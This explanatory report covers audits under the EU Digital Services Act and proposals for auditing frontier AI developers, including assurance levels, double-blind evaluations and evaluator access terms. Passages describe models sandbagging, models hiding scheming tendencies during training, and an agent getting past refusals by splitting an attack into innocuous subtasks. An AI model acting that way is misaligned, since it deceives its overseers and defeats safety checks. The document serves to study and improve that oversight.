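Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG, which has an interest in the subject as one of the auditors, has compared the results of the first two rounds.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports analysed | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
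| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Overall opinions stayed overwhelmingly negative even as negative conclusions on single obligations nearly halved, mostly because a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had a 1% chance of failing each of 78 obligations, and the failures were independent, it would still have a 54% chance of a negative opinion. Readers therefore learn very little from an overall opinion, since a missing line in a transparency report counts as much as a failure to protect children.

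The fall from 11% to 6% is also not fully reassuring, because KPMG seems to have left out the obligations on which auditors gave no conclusion. The three shares add up to 100% in each year without them. For the duty to assess systemic risks, auditors gave no conclusion in 18% of cases in 2025, while 45% of the conclusions due were positive with comments, 32% were positive and 5% were negative.

Auditors reached negative conclusions more often where they could compare a platform's conduct with a clear requirement. The worst result in 2025 was for Article 16(5), which requires platforms to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to contest the decision. Auditors found 43% of platforms in breach, up from 15% the year before.

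KPMG's comparison also has oddities that limit its use as a ranking. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any platform in 2025. Its auditor had judged whole articles of the Act, and KPMG counted each judgement once for every obligation in the article, so a single failure can be counted several times. According to KPMG, BDO gave X an overall negative opinion, without a negative conclusion on any single obligation, because so many matters were under investigation. The Commission's rules do not provide for that combination.

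*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round on 1 December 2026, when it was still incomplete. FTI again found that Pornhub failed to protect minors, and rejected the site's argument that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe alternatives. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its site "very low", but FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal and counterfeit goods were effective enough. KPMG and Deloitte continued to withhold conclusions on matters under investigation. Deloitte left out seven risks for the clothing marketplace Shein for this reason.

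### Audit conclusions and later enforcement

By January 2026 the Commission had opened 15 investigations under the Act, and KPMG counted three that had ended, one with a fine and two with binding promises from the platform. The Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the Act. Because X's auditor, FTI, did not withhold its conclusions during the investigation, this case allows the closest comparison between an auditor's findings and the regulator's.

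The first breach concerned the public archive of advertisements that large platforms must keep. FTI had concluded that X complied and that its archive held the required information, though the search function could be better. X cited the independent audit in its defence, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), but the Commission decided that the archive lacked essential data and obstructed users.

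FTI and the Commission agreed that X had a weakness on deceptive design but disagreed about the main example. FTI had criticised X's lack of a process for finding manipulative features. The Commission objected to one feature, the blue "verified" checkmark, which X sold to subscribers without first confirming who they were. The Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). The third breach was X's restriction of researchers' access to public data. The provision on this access was within FTI's scope, but none of the 72 findings in its summary addresses it.

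FTI, the most critical auditor of the first round, cleared X on one of the three matters for which the Commission fined the company, and only partly anticipated another. FTI's strongest criticisms were about systemic risk. They could not be compared with a ruling because the Commission was still investigating X's compliance with its systemic-risk obligations.

The auditors of TikTok and Meta mostly gave no conclusions that could be compared with the Commission's findings. In the first round, KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's advertising archive. The Commission preliminarily found the archive in breach in May 2025 and later accepted binding commitments from TikTok, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency*. KPMG also gave no conclusion on TikTok's assessment of systemic risks. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found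 that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm from features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, which TikTok disputes (Computer Weekly's *European Commission*).

EY withheld conclusions on 14 provisions for Facebook, including several on reporting illegal content. The Commission preliminarily found problems with this reporting in October 2025. Meta has since promised that users will be able to report such content in two clicks instead of the usual 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. EY also withheld conclusions on how Facebook assesses and reduces systemic risks. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and address the spread of scam advertisements. The risk, which Meta had identified, remained largely unchanged across four annual assessments, as Xinhua's *EU says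 Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports.

These cases show that the public audit reports contained no warning on several matters where the Commission later found fault, but they do not show how often auditors err. In one case, the marketplace Temu, which the Commission has since fined, had not published its first audit by December 2025.

### Disputes over the auditors' methods

The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, argues that auditors withhold conclusions during an investigation because the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission contradicts them. The Commission did contradict FTI's clean finding on X's advertising archive.

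Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, sees no legal basis for the practice. The Act requires auditors to assess compliance, and EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. His objection is especially strong for matters that anyone can observe. An auditor with a Facebook account could have counted the clicks needed to report a post, regardless of what the Commission's files contained. By December 2025 the Commission had not formally answered the question, and auditors were still following the practice a year later.

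Holznagel's second complaint is that the platforms write much of the standard by which auditors judge them. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and EY stated in its audit report that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours in the affected country. EY recorded such definitions and never called one inadequate.

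The Commission's rules encourage this, since they require auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. If a platform meets a benchmark that the auditor thinks is weak, the auditor is supposed to give a "positive with comments" opinion. Holznagel reads the rules more narrowly, as a way to agree on measurements, and wants auditors to interpret the law themselves even if they disagree with one another. That would make results harder to compare, but readers would at least learn when an auditor considered a platform's definition too lenient. FTI partly took this approach by running readability tests on X's terms.

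The problem is greatest for systemic risk, where the law sets no settled benchmark. The Commission's rules require auditors to judge whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its measures are effective. In the first round of audits, most auditors instead checked whether the platform had a documented process and followed it. EY's report on YouTube also contains a general disclaimer of "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". The rules require auditors to test algorithms only where they have reasonable doubts, but Holznagel argues that journalists, researchers and whistleblowers have given them plenty of reasons to doubt.

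Outsiders also struggle to judge the quality of the audits. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the first 19 reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. KPMG found that auditors did not consistently disclose how they had tested each obligation. The auditors' names are blank in the public version of the X report, and FTI declined to attach proof of its expertise because the document might be circulated without restriction.

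The Commission also did not publish its decision against X, which became public in January 2026 only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. Without such decisions, readers of an audit report cannot see what evidence the auditor missed.

Publication delays make the reports less useful as warnings. X's first audit covered events from August 2023, but the public could not read it until late 2024. Comparing one year with the next is also getting harder. In 2026 Meta merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram, cutting their length by 45%, and several platforms changed how they score risks.

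The Commission's rules describe these audits as one of several sources of information for regulators, and the Commission can reach its own conclusions, as it did with X. On 4 December 2026 it opened an evaluation of the whole Act, and it aims to finish by November 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) lists complaint handling and codes of conduct among the evaluation's topics, but not the audits.

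## The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by AVERI

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (16 January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks testing one system. At the highest, several teams permanently check a company that they assume may be cheating. The auditor would state the level in the report, so that readers know what the auditor checked and what it took on trust. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid a problem with audits of online platforms in the EU, where auditors must all reach reasonable assurance but readers often cannot tell how much work supports a conclusion.

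An AI Assurance Level measures confidence in an audit's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favourable. An auditor could report with a high assurance level that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The authors expect most published conclusions to be favourable, because the company can fix problems before the report comes out.

### The authors and their funders

The paper has 48 authors. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, ran the policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI and left in October 2024. He then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in the same week as the paper. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that will run a few pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor. AVERI also argues for policies that would increase demand for audits, and it endorsed the bill that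 became Illinois's audit law.

Some of AVERI's donors have a stake in the field. One, the AI Underwriting Company, has proposed a standard for insuring businesses that use AI, and insurers could use audit results to set their prices. Another, Fathom, is a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI companies under government oversight. Several current and former employees of frontier developers have also donated, though none are executives. No donor provides most of the funding. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

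MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Anyone can check the reasoning in AVERI's paper, so these ties matter little there, but they matter more for its estimates of cost and readiness, which rest on the authors' judgement.

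### What an audit would cover

AVERI defines frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need "deep, secure access to non-public information" for both. The definition covers companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. AVERI mostly sets aside models whose weights anyone can download, and companies that only build products on other developers' models.

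An audit would examine four kinds of risk:

- misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or work on biological weapons
- unintended behaviour, which ranges from an agent deleting critical files to a loss of human control
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights
- social harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or the encouragement of self-harm

The paper compares this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. The list covered all of them except incidents that did little harm or did not involve frontier AI, such as those with self-driving cars. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because a catalogue of past incidents can't include catastrophes that haven't happened yet. The list also leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

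### Why the company and not one model

A developer may release one well-tested model and still be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues describe four "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about the thing it examined.

"Portfolio blindness" means examining only a developer's most visible system and missing the others it runs, including research models, early versions for partners and tools for its own staff. An auditor might correctly report that the public chatbot has good safeguards but never examine an internal agent with wider permissions and weaker filters.

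"Configuration drift" occurs when the system around the model changes, even if the model's weights stay the same. Engineers might give the model access to a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. If the auditor tested the system with the stricter filter, its findings no longer describe what customers are using.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, which AVERI calls non-compositional safety. For example, a model might refuse a direct request to attack a company's network, but an agent built on the same model might still carry out the attack as a series of small tasks that each look like ordinary system administration. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe.

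The fourth error, "boundary mismatch", occurs when a developer protects its public interface well but its stored weights poorly. According to the paper, at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

To avoid these errors, the lead auditor has to look at more than the models. It must know how much computing hardware the company has and what it is used for, because heavy unexplained use could be a sign of an undisclosed model. It must also know who makes decisions and what pressures they face, since this affects how far it can trust the company's documents.

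Few audits could cover all of this. An auditor may still examine a single system, but it should state what would have to be true for the findings to apply to the whole company.

### The four levels

The table gives the paper's main figures. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | Estimated cost | Readiness predicted in January 2026 |
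|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface | Written statements, organisation chart, some documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box, with all safeguards removable | Internal safety documents, decision records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
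| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box for all models, with continuous monitoring | Any system, process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure | Full access for several teams, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system. The auditor runs its own private tests for dangerous capabilities and makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, which it can switch on and off. The paper calls this level of access black-box, although it includes the model's chain of thought and next-word probabilities. To assess the organisation, the auditor reads what the company provides and asks key staff about reporting lines.

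This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic safeguard failures and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not abilities that only skilled testers can elicit, practices that differ from the paperwork, or anything the company deliberately hides. The auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. One small team can do the work after disclosing its conflicts of interest. In the paper's sample conclusion, an auditor with three weeks of access finds "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likens the level to the outside evaluations that developers already commission.

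An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's evaluations to see whether staff ran them as described, and investigates whether the model underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). It compares release checklists and records of escalated concerns with what staff say in interviews. It also develops a statistical signature of the model to check whether customers are getting the version it examined.

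Organisations doing this work would need accreditation, income from several clients and cooling-off periods. They can expose negligence, cherry-picked test results and rules that staff ignore. In the sample conclusion, the auditor has reproduced the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for one deployment. But the auditor assumes that the areas it sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it, so a developer could pass even if it left its riskiest internal model off its list of models.

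Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, discussed deliberate deception as the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The two highest levels are for auditors who must consider that a developer might do something similar.

At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it. Auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them and read internal messages about safety and security. They also do compute accounting, tracing how the company used its chips. If the chips could have performed 100 units of computation in a quarter and the auditors can trace 97, an undisclosed training run cannot have used more than three. With a large enough fleet of chips, three units could still train a powerful model, so the sample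 conclusion rules out only undisclosed runs above an agreed size.

Auditors at AAL-3 should catch most concealment, but they could still miss a fraud that compromised their own monitoring tools, involved multiple parties or began during chip manufacturing. Several accredited auditors would share the work over a period of years, with funding from outside the company. An oversight body would read their unredacted reports and could inspect the audit. Even so, AVERI concedes that a very sceptical reader would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

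AAL-4 is based on arms control, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can. It is intended for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Independently selected teams would inspect data centres without warning and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Employees could earn a bounty for reporting theft or unaccounted-for computing power, and other specialists would try to fool the verification tools. Governments would probably have to take part, and some auditors would need security clearances.

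The aim is to detect even fairly small hidden training runs. In the sample conclusion, the auditors confirm that the company has obeyed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, "even accounting for potential evasion attempts". The remaining risks are an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in cryptography that experts have studied for years.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest counting a company as leading if, in the past year, it has produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They make no recommendation on who should reach AAL-3 or AAL-4.

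### Conclusions that expire

Because developers change their products often, Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It should also define which changes are large enough to matter. When such a change happens, the auditor would flag or downgrade the conclusion until someone has reviewed it. A simpler alternative is to give the conclusion an end date. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes in ways that no longer meet the requirements.

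An audit's conclusion could become outdated within weeks. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that it depends on ten conditions, each with an independent 2% chance of changing in any week. The probability that all ten still hold after four weeks is 0.98^40, or about 45%. After thirteen weeks it is about 7%, so an auditor who took three months to publish would usually be describing a system that had since changed.

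Under AVERI's proposal, how often auditors check something depends on how fast it changes. Governance, safety culture and general security change slowly, so auditors could examine them in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or an incident would prompt its own review. Auditors would monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically and continuously, including the live system's settings and its responses to users.

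This plan depends on auditors noticing the changes. Under the proposal, companies would announce them in advance, but a company that forgot to mention a relaxed filter would keep a conclusion it should have lost. Automatic detection could catch unannounced changes. New techniques may reveal from outside that a model's weights have changed, though their limits are unclear. The paper reports little research on detecting changes to filters or to a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Detection would be most useful there, because engineers can change both much more often than they retrain a model.

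### One number for several qualities

Each AAL combines the length of the audit with the auditor's access, independence and ability to withstand deception. There is a case for combining these qualities, because they partly rise together. For example, an auditor cannot rule out a hidden training run without time, access to the computing records and freedom to report what it finds. A single number is also easier for an insurer or a customer to use than a list.

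But a real audit may not fit any one level. A university team with public money might get three weeks of interface access to one model, while a consultancy chosen and paid by the company might get two years of white-box access. The team would have the funding of AAL-3 but the access of AAL-1, and the consultancy would have the reverse. The level descriptions include no rule for such cases. If the consultancy received the higher level because of its access, readers would overrate its report. AVERI insists on payment from a source other than the company only at AAL-3, though it urges the field to move away from direct payment before the field grows much larger.

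Other frameworks separate some of these qualities. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has one scale for the evidence about a safeguard and another for the independence of whoever produced it. The lowest level of the evidence scale requires only that the safeguard exists. The next levels require a sound design, then performance that meets thresholds the testers set in advance, and the top level requires an independent party to verify the results. The two scales therefore overlap at the top, but a reader can still see when a developer has tested its own safeguard thoroughly and nobody else has checked the results.

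*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) rates each stage of a system's life separately and lets the weakest stage set the overall rating. A similar rule for AALs would give the company-paid consultancy's audit a low level despite the consultancy's two years of access. This would be harsh on a careful consultancy but would give the company a reason to fix the weakest part of the audit.

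Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, grades only the access evaluators receive. In July 2026 it proposed that outsiders examine training as well as the finished model, because a tendency to scheme might appear partway through training and then become hidden. MINT Research describes three tiers of access, in which evaluators would first get intermediate versions of the model, then the training data, and finally records of how the developer responded to warning signs. An AAL-1 auditor receives only the company's own statements about its training process, so it could miss this kind of hidden scheming.

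Brundage and colleagues call their levels preliminary sketches and want a future oversight body to specify them more rigorously. Brundage says the paper offers "only a vision" and that real auditing standards need much more detail. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluators. Brundage regards it as a "bronze standard" and wants AVERI to help develop a gold one.

Until such a standard exists, an auditor could report the qualities separately beside the AAL. AVERI already wants the full report to explain its scope, exclusions and reasoning, but the public summary need only give the scope, the level and the conclusions. People who read only the summary would therefore rely more on the level than readers of the full report, with less information about how the auditor reached it.

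Calling an AAL-1 review an "audit" could also mislead people. AVERI acknowledges that some other fields would not consider such a brief review an audit, because the reviewer relies so heavily on what the company says. AVERI includes it because it still gives better evidence than a company's self-assessment. That is a reasonable argument for doing the review, but "limited-access review" would describe it just as well and would be harder for companies to exploit in their marketing.

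The labels also do not match those of established auditing. AAL-1 shares the name "limited assurance", but no AAL corresponds closely to reasonable assurance. FTI's team spent about five months on its audit of X, which was supposed to reach reasonable assurance but would be AAL-2 if judged by duration alone.

### Cost and readiness

The authors attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates, and those for the upper levels look too low. They estimate several million dollars a year for both AAL-3 and AAL-4, although AAL-4 adds extra teams, surprise inspections and the destruction of hardware. Enron paid Andersen far more than that for an ordinary financial audit.

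The lower levels may also cost more in practice than the estimates suggest. An AAL-1 conclusion covers one system and goes out of date quickly. A developer that released twelve systems in a year and commissioned an AAL-1 audit of each would pay between $3.6 million and $7.2 million. If the paper's estimate for AAL-3 is right, the developer might have had that level's continuous oversight for the same money.

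In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and their predicted dates for both assumed that significant investment would begin soon. AAL-2 needed better ways to protect trade secrets and more uniform methods. The predicted dates are only for when an audit could begin. Confidence at AAL-3 comes partly from years of monitoring, so an audit that started in early 2027 would take much longer to reach that level.

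Some of the work needs no new technology. For example, a developer could vet a few auditors, lend them company laptops and let them work on its premises. The authors think such methods could support early AAL-3 pilots but doubt they would scale. They look to technical tools for wider use. AVERI tried one in the summer of 2026.

### The double-blind test of a Google model

An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's interface has to send the test questions to the developer's computers. If the developer keeps the questions, it can train later models on them and spoil the test. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but this almost never happens, because a leak would give others the product.

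AVERI, Google DeepMind and three other organisations tested a way around this. Google announced the result on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The partners used an enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts data in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed record of which program is running. Each side approved the code before the encrypted model weights and AVERI's encrypted questions entered the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers.

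Approving the code was the hard part, because the software that runs the model also contains trade secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical report by Andrew Trask of the nonprofit OpenMined and 29 others, describes a compromise. The developer may hide parts of its code from the evaluator, but the hidden parts can call only functions on an approved list, none of which can reach the network. The evaluator can then approve code it cannot read, knowing the code cannot send the questions out.

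AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content. AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score for the model, so the public learned that the method worked but learned nothing about Gemini's safety.

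The pilot also fell short of its design. MINT Research reports that some of Google's proprietary code remained outside the approved list and that AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's software to confirm what was in it. AVERI still had to trust Google on several points in this pilot, although *Double Blind Evals* concludes that the method gives both sides "cryptographic guarantees" of confidentiality.

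The pilot was larger than a similar demonstration in 2024 by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five test questions. But the Google pilot still needed only one graphics chip. Isaac and colleagues call the Google model "frontier class", but it was the cheapest in its family and had been generally available since July 2025. It would probably fail the AVERI paper's definition of frontier, which excludes systems more than a year behind the best. The next step is to encrypt clusters of many chips. Encryption should slow the computation by less than 5%, according to the technical report, so the main expense is the labor of reviewing code and negotiating contracts.

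Double-blind testing protects an auditor's questions, which would be useful at any level, but it does not give the auditor deeper access. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that neither evaluator could see the weights. For AAL-3, an auditor would also have to study the calculations inside the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a way to give an evaluator selected measurements of those calculations without the weights, while limiting how much information could leave the enclave. Until someone demonstrates this on a large model, achieving AAL-3 by technical means in early 2027 looks optimistic.

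### Objections about people and consequences

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) summarises the AALs and other audit proposals, and objects that none of them checks whether the people involved understand their own systems. This matters more as AI does more of the research. For example, an AI system might design a training run that nobody at the company could explain, and a manager might still sign every required form. AAL-2 auditors interview staff about how they make decisions, and AAL-3 auditors assess the safety culture. Either could ask the manager to explain the run, but neither level requires it.

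Brundage and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside the company, as US regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested something similar in September 2026. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", since they tend to befriend the people they are supposed to criticise. AAL-3 partly guards against this with several auditors, outside payment and an oversight body. But the descriptions of the levels set no maximum term for a lead auditor, while the EU's platform rules set a limit of ten years.

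There may also be too few auditors. Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and would train academics to help. These measures could staff some AAL-2 audits, but AAL-4 needs several complete teams that share no dependencies.

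Miranda Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, doubts that finding problems is enough. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she said in September. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also reports that a paper she co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", rules that shield established companies from competition. The paper also notes that industry proposals focus on catastrophes and may overlook civil rights. The AVERI scheme is somewhat broader because it includes emotional dependence and self-harm, but its examples don't include discrimination.

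Brundage and colleagues agree that audits cannot work alone. They want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, insurers to consider the results, and an oversight body that can punish bad auditors. These measures would press developers to be audited and auditors to do the work properly, but they would do less to make developers fix the problems auditors find. Brundage and colleagues rely on substantive safety standards with strong incentives to comply for that, and they acknowledge that existing regulation contains few such standards.

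## Access terms between developers and outside evaluators

An auditor can work at one of AVERI's levels only if the developer provides the access that level requires, and in most places no law requires developers to provide it. Outside organisations already test many frontier models under contracts negotiated with the developers. These contracts, most of them confidential, specify which version of the model the evaluator sees, for how long, and what it may publish.

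Some developers are fairly open with outsiders, while others give them almost no access to unreleased models, according to research cited in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and had Google's support.

### OpenAI's published contract terms

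Some of the terms are public because OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes passages from the company's contracts. OpenAI calls the passages illustrative, so a particular evaluator may have agreed to different terms.

Under these passages, an evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication, but it must first submit anything it wants to publish for OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The passages do not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusal or set a deadline for its answer.

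They also define confidential information broadly, to include OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs and whatever the evaluator discovers by using them. If an evaluator finds that an early version of a model can plan a serious cyberattack, and OpenAI retrains the model before releasing it, the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI approves its publication, because the tested version was never released. One passage, apparently from a different agreement, lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

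The contract terms are confidential too, so an evaluator may not be free to tell readers about the conditions it worked under.

OpenAI has approved reports by several evaluators, including Apollo Research, the cybersecurity firm Irregular and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI has refused to approve other reports, or whether evaluators left things out because they expected a refusal.

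OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. No payment depends on the result, but assessors can still have reason to please a developer if they want to be hired again, as auditors in Gujarat did with the plants they audited. An AI evaluator that takes no money has a similar incentive, since it needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

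### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms of their own. In 2025 Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and 25 co-authors wrote AEF-1 for the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. Brundage is a co-author, as are people from several organisations named in *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce's announcement of the network's public launch. They include the chief executive and chief scientist of Transluce and a senior engineer at SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon.

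AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, one is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access needed therefore depends on the claim being tested. Testing whether the public chatbot refuses dangerous requests requires less access than testing what the underlying model can do. AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators see, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own test results and known weaknesses. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

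Applying the standard still requires someone to judge what is sufficient. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, has published its approach. It asks for one version of the model close to what customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards, and another without safety filters or safety training. It tells readers which versions it received. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, and its public reports disclose which arrangement applied. SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions.

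The developer sees SecureBio's report before publication and can identify confidential business information to be removed, but it cannot have a result removed for being unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds biological details that could be dangerous. It tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. If its access was too limited to judge something relevant, it says so in the public report and explains how this probably affects its view of the risk.

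As written, these terms conflict with the passages OpenAI published. SecureBio lets a developer request the removal of certain details, whereas OpenAI reserves the right to approve the whole publication. Yet SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released them, and published its own report on GPT-5.5. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, or OpenAI may have approved the report. Outsiders can't tell which, because the contract is not public.

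### Where the industry's terms differ

An August 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, presents the developers' side of the argument. It describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the company's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, test the same safety claims by their own methods, or add expertise that the company lacks. Assessors who only add expertise are helping the company with its testing rather than checking its claims.

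OpenAI used confirmation when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It had fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed some of its procedures in response and published its reasons for rejecting other recommendations. The reviewers could find flaws in the method, but they would probably not catch mistakes in how OpenAI's staff carried it out.

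The Forum and the evaluators both want independent judgement, clear methods and open discussion of a test's limits. The Forum also insists that outside assessments complement internal testing and do not replace it. Few evaluators would dispute this, since a team with a few weeks' access cannot do the developer's testing for it.

The disagreement is over who decides how deep the assessment goes. In the Forum's account, developers choose when and how deeply assessment would be most informative, and assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary". The Forum counts training data and model weights among the things to protect. The minimum necessary could in theory match the "sufficient" access that AEF-1 requires, but the developer's view of what is necessary will usually prevail, because the developer knows what records and model versions exist and the evaluator often does not.

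The Forum would also let a company's own staff carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they examine. Such staff could not act as the company's auditor under ISAE 3000. The Forum is less specific than AEF-1 about funding models and rules for sharing findings, which it lists as matters for future work.

OpenAI has since moved closer to the evaluators' position on what a report should disclose. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state which claim the test supports, which safeguards were on, how much computing power the evaluator used and how it checked for misleading results. The list does not include access that the evaluator requested but did not get.

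### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that evaluators and developers can describe their arrangements in the same terms. Each level after AL1 includes the access of the one before it.

| Level | The model | Information about the model | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, the chain of thought, a version that does not refuse, filters that the evaluator can switch off | The system prompt, topics covered in training, the safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
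| AL2 | Fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, the filters' responses | Detailed methods of the company's tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal calculations, and direct access to the filters | Full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data, the filters' thresholds | More than 20 working days |

Unlike AVERI's levels, these cover only what the evaluator receives, and not its independence or the confidence its conclusion deserves.

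In practice, access has sometimes fallen short even of AL1. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within developers' reach.

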